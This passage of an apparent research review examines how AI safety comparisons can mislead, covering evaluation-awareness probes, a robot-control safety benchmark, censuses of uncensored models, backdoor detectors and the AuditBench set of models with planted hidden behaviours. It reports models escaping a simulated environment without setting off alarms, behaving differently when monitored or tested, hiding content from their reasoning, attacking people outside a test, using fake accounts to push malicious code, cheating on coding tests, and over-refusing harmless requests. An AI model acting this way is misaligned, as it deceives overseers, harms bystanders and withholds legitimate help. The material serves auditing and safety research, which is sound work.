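| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
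| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Neither measure follows a power law within these families, and in Gemma 2 both fall with size. The two measures can also give conflicting results. The Qwen models with the strongest probe signals did no better than guessing when asked.

Manek also checked whether models had memorised the test questions. Given the first 60% of a question, no model could reproduce the rest well, and Qwen did no better than the other families. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, but models could still have learned about AI tests from other text.

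One study used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, the other used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and only the first included models as large as 70 billion parameters. As with Simpson's paradox, a rising average across one set of families is compatible with a decline in Gemma 2. The decline would, however, contradict a law claimed to hold within every family, provided that the probe measures the same thing in each model.

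Noël (2026) tested that condition in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Researchers who build a probe must choose how to word the prompts that suggest a test and those that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the rest of the text identical. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing only the ordinary-use wording could move the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

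With only four models, large correlations can arise by chance. But when Noël split the test questions into two halves, each wording gave a similar slope in both, so the differences between wordings are not just noise from the questions. The trend was also positive under some wordings and negative under others in Qwen 3 and OLMo-2.

This matters for comparisons because models respond differently to different wordings. The reliability of a comparison is

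σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₘᵥ²/k + σₘᵢ²/n + σᵣ²/kn)

Here σₘ² is the variance due to consistent differences between models, σₘᵥ² is the variance due to models responding differently to wordings, σₘᵢ² is the variance due to models responding differently to test questions, and σᵣ² is the remaining variance. There are k wordings and n sets of questions. A value of 1 would mean that all differences in scores reflect consistent differences between models. With one wording and one set of questions, the reliability was 0.018 for the Qwen 2.5 models. Adding questions without limit would raise it only to 0.021, while adding wordings would raise it to 0.54. Across the three families, the reliability with a single wording ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, far below the usual standard of 0.8.

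Noël also found that a simple word-counting program could separate the test prompts from the ordinary ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). The test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests, so a probe could score well by detecting the format.

Noël could check the power law for only one problem, which is that keeping the best probe score from any layer inflates the result by chance, possibly more in deeper models. Subtracting the expected inflation reduced the correlation between size and score from 0.600 to 0.561, so the inflation doesn't explain the trend. A stronger check would compare each model's score with that of a direction that carries no information about testing, but that would require rerunning all the models. Two of the score files released with the studies also appear to have their layers and test items swapped, and whether a published size trend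 is positive or negative depends on which arrangement is right.

Noël attributes the opposite trends in the two studies to wording, and the experiment shows that wording can reverse a trend. But both studies appear to have built their probes from the same set of about 200 question pairs, so differences in the models or in prompt formatting may explain more of the disagreement than wording does.

### Are open-weight models less safe?

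A large difference between two groups of models can be just as hard to explain. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated a code of medical ethics. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones.

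Releasing a model's weights doesn't change how it responds in this test, so the gap must come from other differences between the groups.

Model size may explain part of the gap between proprietary and open-weight models. The open-weight models go down to 0.6 billion parameters, and in a regression on 45 open-weight models, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of size was associated with a violation rate 10.5 points lower. The proprietary models are probably larger on average, but their sizes are secret, so the regression couldn't include them or show how much of the gap would remain at equal size.

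Newer models were also safer, by 13 points per standard deviation of release date in the same regression. However, proprietary models had lower violation rates at every release date in the sample, so age can't explain the whole gap. Age does still matter for individual models. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest proprietary model in the study, had a violation rate of 93.3%.

The mix of model families may widen the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. Llama models make up 17 of the 46 open-weight models and had an average violation rate of 80.7%. Fourteen of the 46 are medical versions of other models in the sample, so the weaknesses of some base models count more than once. Medical training made little consistent difference, lowering the violation rate in seven of the 14 pairs. Among Google's models, the proprietary Gemini models averaged 28.0% and the open-weight Gemma models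 64.4%, but the two families probably differ in model size too.

Additions outside the model may also have raised the proprietary models' scores. The researchers used these models through the companies' services, which can add filters or hidden instructions, but ran nearly all the open-weight models without either. They turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, but couldn't for Gemini Pro.

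The judge could also be biased. OpenAI's models wrote the instructions and judged the responses, and the researchers checked only 45 responses by hand. But the judge didn't simply favour its own family, since GPT models averaged 36.9% and Claude models 13.5%.

Finally, a model could get a low violation rate by refusing everything. To test for this, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each instruction as a harmless one and counted refusals. Across all 72 models, these refusals had almost no correlation with violations (−0.10). But within the Claude and Gemini families, with seven models each, the correlations were −0.89 and −0.82. Some of the safest versions in these families were therefore also the most likely to refuse reasonable requests, which can't be seen from the correlation across all models.

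### When models recognise the test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Suppose two models would each do something harmful in 20% of real situations, but in only 2% of the tests they recognise as tests. If the first recognises 30% of tests, its measured rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20%, or 14.6%. If the second recognises 90%, its measured rate is 3.8%. The second looks almost four times as safe, although the two are equally dangerous in use.

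If stronger and newer models are better at spotting tests, safety could appear to improve with capability or release date, and proprietary models could have a false advantage.

Recognising a test can also raise a model's harmful-behaviour score. If it raised the rate of harmful behaviour from 20% to 40%, the two models in the example would score 26% and 38%, and the more aware one would look more dangerous. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

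The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran that test and also tests models before their release. Models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's December 2026 findings. A model may take monitoring as a sign that it is being tested, or the reverse.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes noticing a test from acting on it, and calls consistent behaviour in and out of tests "evaluation invariance". In its own audit, Anthropic found internal activations linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without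 that information, nobody can correct the safety scores, even if the measured rate of awareness is accurate.

Measuring awareness is also becoming harder. Researchers often look for it in the reasoning that a model writes before acting. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told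 to. A model might therefore recognise a test without writing anything about it, and a survey that counts written suspicions would miss those cases.

Another AISI result shows how a comparison depends on which runs are counted. In a weakly protected simulated environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and counting every run would lower it to about 16%. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, its suspicion affects which runs count toward the 45% as well as what happens in them.

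XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Comparing the models' scores can't show which, because both may have changed between releases. A more direct approach would be to give one model several versions of a task that differ only in how much they look like a test, and see whether its behaviour changes.

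## Looking for planted or removed behaviour across many models

Some models differ in safety because someone deliberately altered the finished model, either by removing its safety training or by planting a behaviour that appears only in certain situations. With a population of models, auditors can estimate how common such changes are. They can also use models they know to be altered or unaltered to build a detector and measure how many altered models it misses.

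### Counting models without safety training

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted language models altered to comply with requests that the originals refuse. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for names, tags and model cards containing words that uploaders commonly use for such models, then excluded models that don't generate text. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, about 0.4% of the more than 2 million on the site. The share among language models would be higher, because the total includes image and speech models. The 8,608 repositories together had at least 43 million downloads, slightly more than the 38 million of one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

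To check whether the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. The modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The gap is too wide to be explained by the choice of models, but 80% isn't an estimate for all 8,608 repositories, because a script chose the 20 by family, size and age instead of at random. At least ten of the 20 descend from Alibaba's Qwen models, which accounted for about 17% of the repositories before March 2025 and 32% afterwards. The unmodified average is also uncertain, because one of the five models complied with 39% of requests and the other four averaged about 14%.

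The top five accounts received 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%, but many of these accounts mainly repackage models that other people have modified. A later census, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), counted original modified models and compressed copies separately from January 2024 to March 2026. It found 3,471 originals from at least 1,055 producers, and 8,164 copies. Distribution was far more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, whereas 22 producers made 31% of the originals and most producers published only one. The number of repositories also greatly overstates the number of distinct models, since each original had an average of 2.4 copies.

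A keyword search finds some models that don't belong. For example, Sokhansanj's search words included "roleplay", but a model made for roleplay may not have had any safeguards removed. When 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results, GPT-5 rejected about 30% of them. The two searches used different words, so this rate can't simply be applied to Sokhansanj's earlier census.

It is harder to say how many models a keyword search misses. Sokhansanj acknowledges that some uploaders use other names, and a person who wanted to pass off a modified model as the original would avoid the keywords. Unmodified models can also have weak safety training. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, found that a standard release from Mistral complied with 95% of harmful requests. The census therefore measures how many models people advertise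 as modified. To estimate how many are unsafe, researchers would have to draw models at random and test them.

### Training a detector on known backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a coloured patch on an image or an odd phrase. Ordinary tests rarely reveal it, because the testers don't know the trigger. The largest effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results.

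The programme's test teams produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round, the organisers published a labelled training set and kept a test set on government computers. Competing teams submitted programs to estimate the probability that each test model had a trojan. Because teams could submit repeatedly and adjust their programs to the test scores, most rounds also had a holdout set to check for overfitting.

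Some of these detectors used summary statistics of the weights, as the accuracy predictors trained on model zoos did. One team's detector reached an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, but only 0.75 on object-detection models and 0.72 in one of the malware rounds.

Results depended heavily on whether the models shared a pretrained starting point. When they do, an auditor can look for unusual changes from it. Another team's detector did no better than guessing on two of four tasks (0.54 and 0.44) when tested on image classifiers trained from random weights for a separate competition. Sorting each layer's weights by size, which removes the arbitrary order of the neurons, raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorting lowered the scores on models that did share a starting point, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80.

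Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models, but is much less effective on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger takes far more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Detectors built for images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models because there are too many possible triggers to search. The evidence for language models is also limited, since one round had only 12 models for training and 12 for testing. If half of the test models had trojans, an AUROC for that round would be based on only 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model.

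Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, which is probably a far higher share than in any public collection. Suppose a detector flags 90% of models with a backdoor and 5% of those without. In a balanced test set, 95% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If only one model in 200 has a backdoor, that figure drops to 8%, although the detector's AUROC is the same.

An auditor could still use such a detector to estimate how common backdoors are. If it flags a share s of models with a backdoor and a share q of clean ones, and flags a share f of the whole collection, then the share with a backdoor is

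p = (f − q) / (s − q)

In the example, f is 5.4% and the estimate of p is correct at 0.5%. But if the false-positive rate q on public models were 5.4% instead of 5%, the same count would be consistent with no backdoors. Public models differ from TrojAI's clean ones in many ways, so nobody can know q that precisely without checking many flagged models by other means.

### Comparing a model with its original

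An auditor who has the original can look directly at what changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original's weights from those of the fine-tuned model:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original)

The method then finds the directions in which this difference most affects a layer's output, and keeps 20 for each of two matrices in every layer. While the model runs, the method measures how closely its activations align with each direction, and flags any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far. Across nine setups with backdoored language models, this flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary inputs.

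With n ordinary inputs and t directions, the chance that the latest input raises a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, because it has a 1/n chance of having the highest value in any given direction and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% only after about 256,000 ordinary inputs, though the actual rate can be much lower. The range also widens after each alarm, so a second use of the same trigger may go unnoticed if nobody acts on the first.

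The method flags inputs, not models, so it helps someone who is already running a suspect model, but it can't certify a model before use. It was less reliable for broader changes. On three models whose makers had trained them to forget a topic, it detected between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic.

Messenger's scanner classifies whole models, taking less than a minute for each. It measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless prompts, in standard deviations, on the theory that removing safety training shrinks the gap. In a test on 14 models, with the threshold for each set using the other 13, it classified 10 correctly (71%). The 95% interval would be about 42% to 92% even if the 14 models were independent, but nine of them come from the Llama 3 series.

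One modified model had a normal gap, but Messenger reports that comparing it with the original exposed the change. However, its similarity to the original was 0.84, above the paper's cut-off of 0.8, so it would have passed on that criterion alone. Another model complied with 97% of harmful requests while its gap and direction stayed nearly intact, so neither check detects that kind of change.

### What planted behaviours can teach

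Backdoors and missing refusals are fairly specific things to look for, but an auditor may also have to find a harmful tendency without knowing what it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, to compare ways of doing this. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a hidden preference for one country's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Each model learned one behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and received one of two kinds of training to stop it from confessing, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

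An AI agent then questioned each model, either through ordinary chat alone or with one of various extra tools, and made ten guesses about what the model's makers had planted. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the audited model to continue.

How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing only on the easiest group would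 have given a far too optimistic view of the tools.

Researchers could have found this only by using models with known answers. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. With planted behaviours, researchers can count how often auditors miss them and see where each investigation went wrong. In one case, a tool pointed to features of programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. AI auditors can also repeat the exercise with a new tool, which human auditors can't do once they know the answer.

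However, the success rate measured on planted behaviours is neither an upper nor a lower limit for behaviours that arise unplanned. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be too easy, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, while a tendency that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely. But unplanned behaviours could also be easier to find. A model that accidentally learns to flatter users has not been trained to hide it, and the fault may show up in everyday use, whereas the maker of a backdoor picks a trigger that nobody is likely to try.

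The 56 models also share one base model and have only 14 behaviours among them, so the effective sample size for generalising to other behaviours or base models is well below 56.

Testing a detector on a kind of planting it wasn't built for gives some idea of how well it transfers. In TrojAI, a detector trained on small image classifiers with one trigger reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 on classifiers with a different trigger. This is encouraging, but the same team planted both triggers in similar networks.

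Researchers can also try a method on models in which they planted nothing. Zhong and Raghunathan applied theirs to three public chat models and found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. For one of the three, OLMo, they confirmed findings in its published training data. This shows that the method can find things nobody planted, though there is no list of everything it should have found. Even the "clean" models used to train a detector may have weaknesses like backdoors, since Reese and colleagues found that models can develop these on their own, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass.

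### When a search finds nothing

Suppose auditors test 300 models and find a certain harmful behaviour in none of them. If a share p of all models had it, the chance of missing it in n independent, randomly chosen models would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 models, the limit is 0.99%, so the behaviour could still exist in about one model in 100. On a site with 2 million models, that would be about 20,000 models. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would require testing about 3,000 models.

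This assumes that the test reveals the behaviour whenever it is present. If it does so for only a share s of affected models, the limit becomes 1/s times as high:

| Share of affected models that the test reveals | Highest plausible share of models affected |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 51% | 1.9% |
| 22% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 20% |

The two middle rows use the AuditBench averages for the easiest and hardest groups. Nobody knows s for an unplanned behaviour, and it would be lower still if a model detects the test and suppresses the behaviour. If the test never contains a backdoor's trigger, s is close to zero and finding nothing sets no useful limit.

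The 300 models also have to be independent. If they come from 20 base models in equal numbers and always inherit the behaviour from their base, the effective sample size is 20 and the limit is 14%, even with a perfect test.
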